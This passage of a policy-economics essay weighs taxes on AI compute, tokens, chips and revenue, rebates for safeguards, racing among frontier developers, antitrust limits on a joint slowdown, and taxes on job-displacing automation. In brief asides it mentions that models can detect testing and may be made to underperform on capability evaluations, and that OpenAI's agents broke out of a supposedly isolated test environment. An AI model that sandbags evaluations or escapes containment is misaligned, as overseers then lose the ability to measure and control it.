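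The drafters of Biden's order noticed the problem of small specialized models. They set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general figure. The tax on a run of that size would be $10,000. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, used roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so its tax would be $200,000. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, but the tax would have been almost the same if they had included them. A higher rate for biological models would help, but to cover other dangerous specialties in the same way, officials would have to identify each one in advance.

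A compute tax would also overcharge large, harmless runs like the weather model in the table. Exempting particular fields would fix this, but it would give developers a reason to describe general models as specialized ones.

Researchers disagree about whether compute is a good enough proxy for risk even to set thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support compute thresholds, some reject compute as a poor proxy, and others would use it only together with better measures. The best defense is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that tests can't anticipate every danger from an advanced model, whereas compute is objective and lets regulators act early. This is a good reason to use compute to choose which developers to examine, but a much weaker reason to use it to set how much they pay, because a tax can be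 wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand on models that a threshold would handle tolerably well.

### Other things to tax

Companies already count tokens for billing, and misuse probably increases with use. But Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens largely misses the development of new models. A tax on token sales would also have missed the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents were working for OpenAI itself, not for a customer. Inefficient models also use far more tokens for the same task, as the National Law Review notes, so they would be taxed more without being any more dangerous.

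Chips are easier to count than operations, and a tax on them would cover both training and use. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second for four years does about 1.26 × 10^23, so a tax of $100 per 10^21 FLOP is equivalent to about $12,600 per chip. The owner would pay this upfront whether the chip was used to train a frontier model or for low-risk work such as translating menus. Owners of existing chips would pay nothing, and once a developer had paid, the tax would give it no further reason to train less.

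Sammet and Wale would base their tax on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They don't want to tax data alone, because a researcher counting the most common words on the internet would then owe a large tax on a harmless project. But parameters multiplied by data is roughly proportional to training compute, so their tax base has mostly the same faults. Its main advantage is that the rate can vary with the type of data.

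Revenue is the easiest of these tax bases to audit, but it is the least closely tied to the risk. A company that trained a dangerous model would owe no tax on it if it never sold the model or gave it away for free.

Of the possible tax bases, measured dangerous capability is closest to the harm. For instance, evaluators could test how much a model helps a novice attacker, and the tax could rise with the score. But developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the test, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Developers also wouldn't know the tax when deciding whether to train a model, because it can't be tested until it exists. It would be sensible to combine the two measures, using training compute to decide which developers must pay a deposit and submit to testing, and test results to decide how much of the deposit they get back.

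### Rebates for safeguards

Under a plain compute tax, the hypothetical developer would owe the same amount even if it did the $10 million of extra testing that would halve its risk. It could lower its tax only by training with less compute, which may not make anyone safer.

A rebate can correct this if it equals the fall in expected harm. The developer would spend $10 million on the tests, get $50 million back and come out $40 million ahead. If the rebate covered only the cost of the tests, the developer would gain nothing by running them, and the same policy would also refund expensive safeguards that don't work.

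Someone has to verify that the safeguards work. In July, OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated, so a rebate based on its word would have paid it for isolation that failed. An outside team could try to break out of the environment before the government pays the rebate, and the government could hold back part of it for a year or two in case something goes wrong. Faivre and Cen warn that when benchmarks determine exemptions, companies may pass the test without reducing the underlying risk much. Surprise tests that change regularly would help, but they would also make the rebate harder to predict.

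Deciding that the tests are worth $50 million requires the kind of risk estimate that taxing compute was supposed to make unnecessary. Fixed percentage rebates for a few broad classes of safeguard would be cruder but easier to run. Rebates also inherit the faults of the tax base. The developer of the distilled copy pays only $10 million in tax, so no rebate could provide the right reward of $50 million.

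### The 2026 debate

Few of the people who proposed compute or token taxes in 2026 were thinking about catastrophes. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who want to slow down job losses and those who want to replace lost tax revenue. The economist Simon Johnson, for example, has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want AI governance researchers to study token taxes as a way to protect government revenue and living standards. Sammet and Wale are unusual in wanting a tax mainly to slow progress toward dangerous AI.

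The most detailed token tax is Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act. According to PolicyRisk, its rates would start at about 2% for tokens and 3% for transactions, and companies would pay on the higher of the two measures. In an interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said the second measure is there in case companies redefine the token. A company running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That condition suits a tax about jobs, but it means a criminal using the same model for hacking would owe nothing.

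Other proposals have very different rates. The hedge fund Bridgewater estimates that a 35% token tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026). The fund would use the money to buy shares in AI companies for citizens. Separately from the tax, it wants closer oversight of companies with a large share of computing capacity, including interviews with their staff about safety.

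The investor Mark Cuban suggested a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, which he thinks could raise up to $10 billion a year, according to HeadTopics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure*. At 50 cents, the tax would add 5% to the price of tokens that sell for $10 a million and double the price of tokens that sell for 50 cents a million. In percentage terms, it would therefore raise prices most for the cheapest models, which are seldom the most dangerous. Britain's Institute for Public Policy Research wants an international token tax. This would require regular audits of AI companies, and the institute doubts that Britain alone could get foreign companies to accept them, according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026).

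Critics mostly attack the economic versions of a compute tax, but some of their objections also apply to a safety tax. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, relies on a classic result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should avoid taxing goods that firms use to make other goods. Firms use compute for drug discovery, fraud detection and much else, so taxing it raises costs down the supply chain. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, also prefer to tax final AI services. This is a strong argument against using compute to raise revenue, but the result assumes that production doesn't harm outsiders. If a steel mill's coal smoke makes its neighbors ill, taxing the smoke is efficient even though the steel goes into cars. A compute tax can be justified in the same way, but only up to the expected harm.

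Albrecht also suggests that compute may deserve a subsidy, because companies learn from one another's training and new uses benefit people who never paid for them, but doubts that anyone could design one well. Even a well-designed subsidy should be separate from the risk tax, like a reward for vaccine research.

Albrecht also objects that nobody can define taxable compute without either leaving loopholes or taxing laptops and video games. The exemption avoids taxing laptops and video games, since a laptop performing 10 trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. But it doesn't close the loopholes, as the distilled copy shows.

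Writing for the Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the tax base is too small to raise much money. Even a 100% tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending wouldn't cover the federal deficit. But a corrective tax can succeed while raising very little. Michel also expects workers to bear much of the burden, because companies would invest less and wages would grow more slowly. Some of that would happen, but if a training run goes ahead only because its developer can ignore the expected harm, canceling it leaves society better off, and the government can use the tax revenue to compensate workers.

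The Reason Foundation objects that computing is not a vice like smoking, and that a general cut in AI use would do far more harm than good. But governments have good reason to tax the pollution from driving, which isn't a vice either. The second objection is fair against a tax on all computing, but much weaker against a tax on a few of the largest training runs, because people could still use existing models untaxed.

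*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes four objections to a compute tax. Two of them, that AI will not cause mass unemployment and that the tax would do little to preserve the tax base, do not bear on catastrophic risk. A third is that the tax would slow productivity growth. This is true to some extent, and the slowdown is justified only if the danger is real and the tax reduces it.

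ITIF's remaining objection is that AI development would move abroad. This is harder to answer, because a catastrophe that began in another country could still kill Americans. The best reply is that a $100 million tax is only 5% of the cost of the hypothetical run, and that American export rules already limit where developers can take the chips. But if the risk were 1 in 1,000, the tax would be $10 billion, five times the cost of the run, and a developer would have a strong reason to leave.

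## Setting the rate when a few developers race

A tax equal to the expected harm is right for a firm with no power over prices and no rival to beat, like the one with the gas generators. Frontier developers are racing rivals, which usually raises the right tax, and they may also have power over prices, which lowers it.

### Market power

A monopolist keeps its price above its costs, so it sells less than would be best for society if its product did no external harm. James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a tax equal to the harm would cut the monopolist's sales further and could leave society worse off than no tax. A. H. Barnett derived the correct rate in *The Pigouvian Tax Rule Under Monopoly* (1980).

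Society wants sales to grow until the price P equals the private cost m of one more unit plus the harm h it does. The monopolist looks at its revenue instead. To sell one more unit it has to lower its price, so the sale brings in only P × (1 − 1/|e|), where |e| is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With a tax of t per unit, the monopolist stops where this equals m + t. At the efficient level of sales m is P − h, which gives

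t = h − P/|e|

Suppose the price at the efficient level of sales is $10 per million tokens and the elasticity is 2, so P/|e| is $5. If a million tokens do $3 of harm, the right tax is $3 − $5 = −$2, which is a subsidy. The private cost is then $7, and at this elasticity an untaxed monopolist would charge twice that, $14, which is more than the $10 social cost. If the harm is $8, the right tax is $8 − $5 = $3. The private cost is then $2, and an untaxed monopolist would charge only $4, which is less than the social cost.

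The correction shrinks as more firms compete. If four identical firms each chose how much to sell, it would be a quarter as large as with a single firm, and the tax for the $3 harm would be $1.75.

AI prices in 2026 probably include some markup, but the evidence is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that the largest model provider on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models, had 19% of use. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, was about 1,150. A monopoly scores 10,000, and U.S. merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and a company that has built its products around one model may pay more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes models as becoming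 a commodity after the release of cheap Chinese ones. Yet use of closed models also kept growing, which suggests many buyers will still pay extra for them.

A developer can lose money overall and still have a markup in Barnett's sense, because the formula compares the price with the cost of serving one more token and leaves out training costs.

A tax on training affects a decision that is closer to yes or no. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a single developer deciding whether to deploy a risky model early. The developer makes the best choice for society if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does equals the ratio of consumers' gains to its profit. If users gained $1 for every $2 of profit, the developer should pay two-thirds of the harm, or about $67 million of the $100 million in the hypothetical run. That $33 million reduction is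 small compared with the uncertainty about the $100 million. It also doesn't address high prices, because a discount on the training tax doesn't reduce the cost of serving a token.

### Why racing developers go too fast

*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), in the Minnesota Law Review, argues that a little market power might be good for AI because the profits reward innovation. Those profits also give developers a reason to hurry, which is a problem when the technology is dangerous.

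The classic model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so being safer makes it harder to win. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each thinks a safe win by the other would be half as good as its own. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. So the leader stops at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If neither team saw any value in the other's safe win, the leader would stop at 0.2.

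Fear of a disaster may not do much to stop firms from racing. Suppose deploying an AI system early has a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of two firms $50 billion. If a firm's rival will deploy at the same risk anyway, the firm expects to lose $5 billion whether it goes first or not, so only the prize for going first affects its choice. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect, and finds that firms may race even when they expect a net loss from racing. A charge that only the deploying firm pays doesn't cancel out. In Tan's two-player model, making that firm liable for twice the loss that one player would suffer ends this kind of race.

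Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find nearly the opposite, that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In their model, two firms watch each other and can slow down in response, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Real developers see some of what their rivals do, usually late, so their behavior probably falls between the two models' predictions.

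Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect by modeling three labs that race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab bears only part of the danger it adds, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit chosen to maximize their joint payoff would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they acted together.

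Most of that gap comes from the prize. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest to fit them. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the 33 falls to about 7. Gan's common limit also ignores losses to everyone outside the labs, so the best speed for society could be even slower.

All these models assume that coming first is worth a lot. Choi and colleagues give three reasons why it might be: early users supply data that improves a model, a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers find it hard to switch. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a leader ahead. The OpenRouter shares fit this view better, since no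 developer has taken most of that market. But developers act on the prize they expect, which may be much larger than today's market.

### A tax in a two-firm contest

A simple contest shows what a tax does to a race. Two developers compete for a prize V. Each chooses how much effort x to make at a cost of c per unit, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The first developer's expected profit is

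V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c × x₁

One more unit of effort raises its expected prize by V × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², and it keeps adding effort until this gain equals c. The second developer does the same, so they make equal efforts, the gain becomes V/(4x), and

x = V/(4c)

Suppose the prize is $40 billion and effort consists of training runs that cost $2 billion each. Each developer then does five runs. A tax of $500 million per run raises the cost of a run by 25% and cuts the number each developer does by 20%, to four. The odds stay even, and each developer still spends $10 billion, now $8 billion on runs and $2 billion on tax, so its expected profit doesn't change. The tax replaces spending on runs that only offset the rival's. A tax of $100 million, the expected harm in the hypothetical run, would cut the number of runs by less than 5%.

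The right tax in a race can be much higher than the harm. At four runs each, another run would add $2.5 billion to a developer's expected prize, and all of it would come out of the rival's chances. Suppose the run would be worth $2.1 billion to society as a whole, would cost $2 billion and would do $100 million of expected harm. Its benefit just equals its full cost, so four runs each is the efficient number. Getting there takes the $500 million tax, five times the harm:

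tax = harm + prize taken from the rival − value of the run to society

With these numbers, the tax is $100 million + $2.5 billion − $2.1 billion, or $500 million. If a run were worth more to society than it took from the rival, the tax should be lower than the harm, and possibly negative. That could happen if AI brought large benefits that developers couldn't charge for, so anyone setting the rate needs to estimate the benefits as well as the danger.

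### Making care pay

The $500 million tax slows both developers but, like any plain tax on compute, gives neither a reason to be more careful. If one developer spent $10 million per run on tests that halve the risk and its rival didn't, it would lose about $40 million of expected profit, and its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 49.9%. With the $50 million rebate for each tested run, it would instead gain about $160 million, and its chance of winning would rise to 50.4%. The rival would then want to test too. Once both did, their chances would be even again, and they would carry out about 2% more runs, each at half the risk.

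Safeguards that take time are harder to pay for. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected stake by 2.5% by improving its odds. On a stake of $100 billion, a month of extra testing would cost the lab $2.5 billion, and a rebate based on $50 million of avoided harm would not cover that. If a rule made every developer wait the same month, none would lose its place in the race.

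Safety requirements also need something to restrain speed. If Gan's three labs all had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs also faced a common limit on research. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

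A tax on all compute could reduce safety, because safety research uses compute too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their compute between safety and performance, where better performance makes safety harder to achieve. Safety here means the odds that a developer causes no disaster. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute that goes into them, and a tax leads developers to cut both uses by 20%. If a 1% gain in performance lowers safety by 2%, the benefit of lower performance outweighs the loss of safety research, and safety rises by about 12%. If it lowers safety by only 0.5%, safety falls by about 5%. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, which is a good reason to exempt compute that auditors can confirm was used for safety tests.

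Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a related result for firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but in a market with few firms it can still lower the risk, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". This is an argument against a tax that only reduces developers' budgets, but a much weaker one against a tax that makes speed expensive relative to safety.

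### Rich, new and trailing developers

Even a developer that didn't care about profit would do fewer runs under the tax if its budget were fixed. In the contest, a developer with $10 billion to spend could afford only four runs with the tax, instead of five without it. The objection that the richest developers would just pay the tax applies only to those whose backers would cover any cost.

State backing is a bigger problem. If a government refunded the tax to one of the two developers, that developer would do 4.9 runs and the other just under four, raising the first developer's odds of winning to 56%. The two would still do fewer runs in total than without a tax, but the tax would hardly slow the developer with the refund. A foreign rival outside the tax would have the same advantage. Unlike a tax, a cap or a license would bind a state-backed developer.

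A flat annual fee works differently from a tax on each run. With three developers and no fee, each would do 4.4 runs and expect a profit of $4.4 billion. A fee of $5 billion would keep the third one out. The other two would go back to five runs each and expect $5 billion after paying the fee, more than they would earn without it. A fee like this would mainly protect incumbents, which critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn government intervention could do.

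Keeping the third developer out reduces the danger in these models. The contest has 10 runs with two developers and 13.3 with three, and in Gan's calibration the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three. But a tax of about $670 million per run would also bring three developers down to 10 runs, without anyone deciding who could compete. Customers would still have a third supplier, which helps to keep prices down.

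Charging the leader a higher rate could make the race more dangerous, even if it seems fairer. In the Armstrong example, halving the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the safety it can maintain while staying ahead, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Jensen and colleagues find that when better performance makes safety much harder, helping the more productive developer is often safer than helping the other one catch up. They also find that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. A lower rate should therefore depend on verified safeguards rather than reputation.

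The developer that trails may be the one most tempted to neglect safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people playing a race game in which unsafe development was faster. They often chose it even when the risk to themselves was highest. A game is weak evidence about what companies would do, but a developer that expects to lose has no lead to protect and little reason to protect its reputation. Since it may also train with less compute, and so pay less tax, it needs minimum safeguards that it can't avoid by paying the tax.

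### When the right rate depends on rivals

The harm from one developer's speed includes the effects of how the others respond. If one of the two developers in the contest cut back from five runs to two, the other would cut back too, but only to 4.3. Gan similarly finds that when one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the same limit on all three would bring. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one lab would lead its rivals to speed up. A tax on one developer alone could therefore do more or less good than the change in that developer's runs suggests, depending on how its rivals respond, which officials would have to guess.

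Officials could try to build that response into the rate, but a separate rate for each developer that rose with its rival's training would be a mistake. Each developer could then raise the other's tax by training more. A common rate that rises with the industry's total training avoids this, because a developer that pushes up the rate also pays it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can persist, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. So once a tax has slowed both firms, the government might be able to lower the rate without restarting the race.

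That depends on developers seeing what their rivals are doing. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a developer at full speed, and a developer can hide its progress for six months. A developer that secretly speeds up while its rival keeps pace with safety research gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival notices. The delay would be shorter if the government published the regular reports of training compute that a compute tax already requires.

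Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close cut more corners. But in their model, each team chooses once and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can at first tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop, and only very fast detection makes stopping self-sustaining. Quick reports of how much training each developer is doing are therefore probably safer to publish than rankings of how capable their unreleased models are.

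### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused too. The contest shows why they might. If both developers agreed to do two runs each, they would each expect a profit of $16 billion instead of $10 billion. But if one kept the agreement, the other could earn $18.7 billion by secretly doing 4.3 runs.

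Such an agreement might also be illegal. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action against the four companies in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. The court must decide whether public statements like these amount to an agreement.

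The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A tax fits both exceptions because Congress sets the rate and each developer then decides alone how much to train, without promising its rivals anything. Cheating is no longer a problem either, because a developer pays more tax if it trains more.

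Developers could lobby for the tax together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't stop companies from jointly seeking legislation, even if they intend it to hurt competitors. The same protection would cover incumbents campaigning for the $5 billion flat fee.

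## Whether job displacement justifies a corrective tax

Many supporters of taxing compute or tokens are mainly worried about jobs. Economists' standard answer is that losing a job to a cheaper method is a pecuniary effect, like the translator's lower fee, and calls for insurance or transfers instead of a corrective tax.

Suppose a company pays a customer support agent $50,000 a year, and AI can do the same work for $15,000. If the agent then finds another job at $40,000, the agent loses $10,000 a year, while the company or its customers gain $35,000. Society would still be $25,000 better off after the agent was fully compensated, because it keeps the support work and gains the agent's new work. A tax high enough to save the job would prevent that gain.

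This answer assumes that a displaced worker finds work fairly soon and can pay the bills in the meantime, and that the wage reflects what labor costs society. The arguments for a corrective tax apply when one of these assumptions fails.

### Lost customers

A laid-off worker is also a customer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a case for a tax on this fact. In their model, an industry has N identical firms, and each chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Every automated task puts one person out of work, which costs the industry sales of

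ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products. The firm that automates the task bears only 1/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. The corrective tax on each automated task is therefore

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Suppose ten firms pay workers $100 per task and AI can do a task for $30. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35, and the firm that automated it bears $3.50 of that loss. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI into the next task rises by $1 for each percentage point of tasks already automated.

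A firm saves $70 in wages on each task it automates, so it stops at 66.5% of tasks, where automating the next one would cost $66.50 to integrate and $3.50 in its own lost sales. If the ten firms chose a common rate to maximize their total profit, they would count the full $35 in lost sales across all ten and stop at 35%. A tax of $31.50 per automated task brings them down to that rate.

The firms can't hold automation to 35% by agreement, because each would profit more by breaking it. If they all automate at 35%, automation adds about $6.10 to a firm's profit for every task it performs, compared with about $1.20 if they all automate at 66.5%. But a firm that went to 66.5% while the others stayed at 35% would gain about $11.10.

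Several popular policies hardly change this incentive. A tax on profits doesn't change which automation rate is most profitable. A universal basic income raises each firm's sales by the same amount no matter how much that firm automates. Even if firms had to give all their profits to workers, and workers spent half of that money on the industry's products, the automation rate would fall only to 63.6%.

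The right tax depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers recover.

| Share of pay recovered | Firms automate | Rate with the highest joint profit | Tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% | $31.50 |
| 60% | 68% | 50% | $18 |
| 90% | 69.5% | 65% | $4.50 |
| 120% | 71% | 80% | A subsidy of $9 |

In the last row, workers move to better-paid jobs and firms automate too little, because each firm gets only a tenth of the extra sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is unlikely, since displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

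### Whether lost sales are a loss to society

In the basic model, a firm produces the same output whether people or machines do the work. When laid-off workers spend less, prices fall until all the output sells, so buyers save exactly as much as firms lose in revenue. The lost revenue is therefore a pecuniary externality too. A cartel would choose the 35% rate, which isn't necessarily the best rate for everyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that workers and owners both lose from the higher rate, but they count money incomes and leave out the benefit of lower prices. Society does lose the output of people who stay idle, but that loss doesn't depend on how many firms share the market.

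The money that the firm stops paying its worker doesn't disappear either. Of the $100, $30 goes to the AI supplier and the rest goes to the people who integrate the AI and to the firm's owners. Demand falls only if these people spend less of it than the worker would have. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. In an extension where owners spend half their profits there, the firms in the example would still automate 63.6% of tasks. But the model continues to treat money that owners spend in other industries, or invest in data centers, as lost. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because layoffs elsewhere also reduce its sales.)

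Workers spend more of their income than owners, so automation could well reduce demand across the economy. If prices and wages are slow to adjust, output falls, which is a real loss. In a numerical example from *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation raises potential output by 10% and the share of income going to capital from 40% to 43%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output ends up about 7% lower than before. If it instead sets interest rates to maintain full employment, output rises by the full 10%.

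The external cost of a layoff depends on the central bank. If the bank is keeping total spending on target, it offsets the laid-off worker's lost spending, and the tax needed to correct for lost demand is close to zero.

Fornaro and Wolf describe two limits to this. In the early years, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so inflation has to lower real wages instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which the central bank can't set.

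Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, write that a central bank can't direct spending to the industries that AI affects, so a rate cut that helps workers there also raises prices in other industries. In their model, restoring full employment after a wave of automation requires a rate cut of 3.34 percentage points. They also warn that offsetting the job losses completely could delay a shift that the economy has to make anyway.

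Fornaro and Wolf would support the central bank with employment subsidies or labor tax cuts. These raise workers' incomes and hold down employers' costs without requiring firms to give up productive automation. A tax on automation to protect demand makes the most sense in a slump when interest rates are already at zero and the legislature refuses to subsidize employment. Even then, a tax in one country could push some automation abroad.

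### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) makes a better argument for a tax, because it doesn't depend on a shortage of demand. People who lose their occupation to a machine often earn very little while they search or retrain, and then partly recover. They would like to borrow against their later earnings, but lenders usually refuse.

Suppose slower automation would raise a displaced worker's pay by $5,000 this year and lower it by $6,000 in five years. Someone who could borrow freely at 2% would refuse this trade, since borrowing $5,000 today would mean repaying only about $5,520 in five years. Someone who has run out of savings and can't borrow might accept it. Firms decide how fast to automate by comparing profits over time at the market interest rate, so they ignore the higher value these workers place on early income. The harm is pecuniary because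 it works through wages, but it is still inefficient because the credit market doesn't work well.

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In the model, the best policy is a temporary tax on investment in automation. It starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22.

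The tax raises overall welfare by only 0.20%. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of consumption, but other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The earlier working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), estimated an overall gain of about 4%, so the result depends heavily on how the model is built. The gain would also be larger if wages in automated jobs fell behind faster than they did after 1980, as many people expect with AI.

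Social insurance weakens the case for the tax. If the government could get enough money to displaced workers while their incomes are low, it would have no reason to slow automation. The 0.20% gain is on top of unemployment benefits that replace 40% of earnings. To help displaced workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to give them about $19,000 each on average. That would have cost roughly $1.1 trillion for the 1980 workforce, while the comparable federal program for workers displaced by trade has a budget worth about $28 billion in the same terms.

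However, the $1.1 trillion is money transferred between people rather than resources used up, and only part of it is a true cost. Government loans that workers repay once their earnings recover would address the borrowing problem more directly and cost less. Beraja and Zorzi themselves don't insist on a tax. Governments that already subsidize investment in automation could temporarily reduce the subsidy, or they could require severance pay.

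### Taxes, towns and training

Job loss also costs the government money. Suppose an employer spends $60,000 a year on a worker, of which $18,000 goes to tax and $42,000 to the worker. Almost untaxed AI can do the job for $50,000, so the employer gains $10,000 by switching. If the worker stays out of work, the government loses $18,000 in tax and may have to pay benefits too. Society is at least $8,000 worse off, even if the worker doesn't mind leaving. This is a genuine externality, but it lasts only until the worker finds a job that brings in about as much tax.

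*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labor at between 25.5% and 33.5%, and software and equipment at about 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. The best rates in the paper's model are about 18% for labor and 27% for capital, and with those rates there would be no reason to tax automation as well. If Congress left the existing taxes alone, the best automation tax would be 10.15%, which would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%.

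A higher tax on all equipment would be a poor substitute for the automation tax, because it would also discourage firms from buying machines for work that nobody would sensibly do by hand. The automation tax is meant to deter firms only where a machine would save them little and still put someone out of work.

In other models, too, the best tax is sometimes zero. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a robot tax should decline to zero as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations with automation in mind. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) that a government should start taxing AI only when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, as they might if AI became capable enough.

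When many people in one place lose their jobs at once, the whole community can suffer. The surge of Chinese imports eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million U.S. jobs between 2000 and 2007 and devastated manufacturing towns, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). Lower house prices in such a town are a pecuniary effect, since they hurt sellers but help buyers, while cuts to school funding are a real loss to the children there. A uniform national tax would charge as much for a layoff in a booming city as for one in a town with a single large employer, so aid to the affected towns would be better targeted.

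Entry-level jobs also train people whom other firms later hire. A firm that replaces a trainee with AI has little reason to consider what those other firms lose, so the lost training may be a further externality. But a subsidy for training would address it more directly than a tax on automation would.

### The evidence in late 2026

If displaced workers soon find similar jobs, most of these externalities are small. AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026. The Harvard Gazette reports that the US unemployment rate was about 4.1% in September, and EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October analysis.

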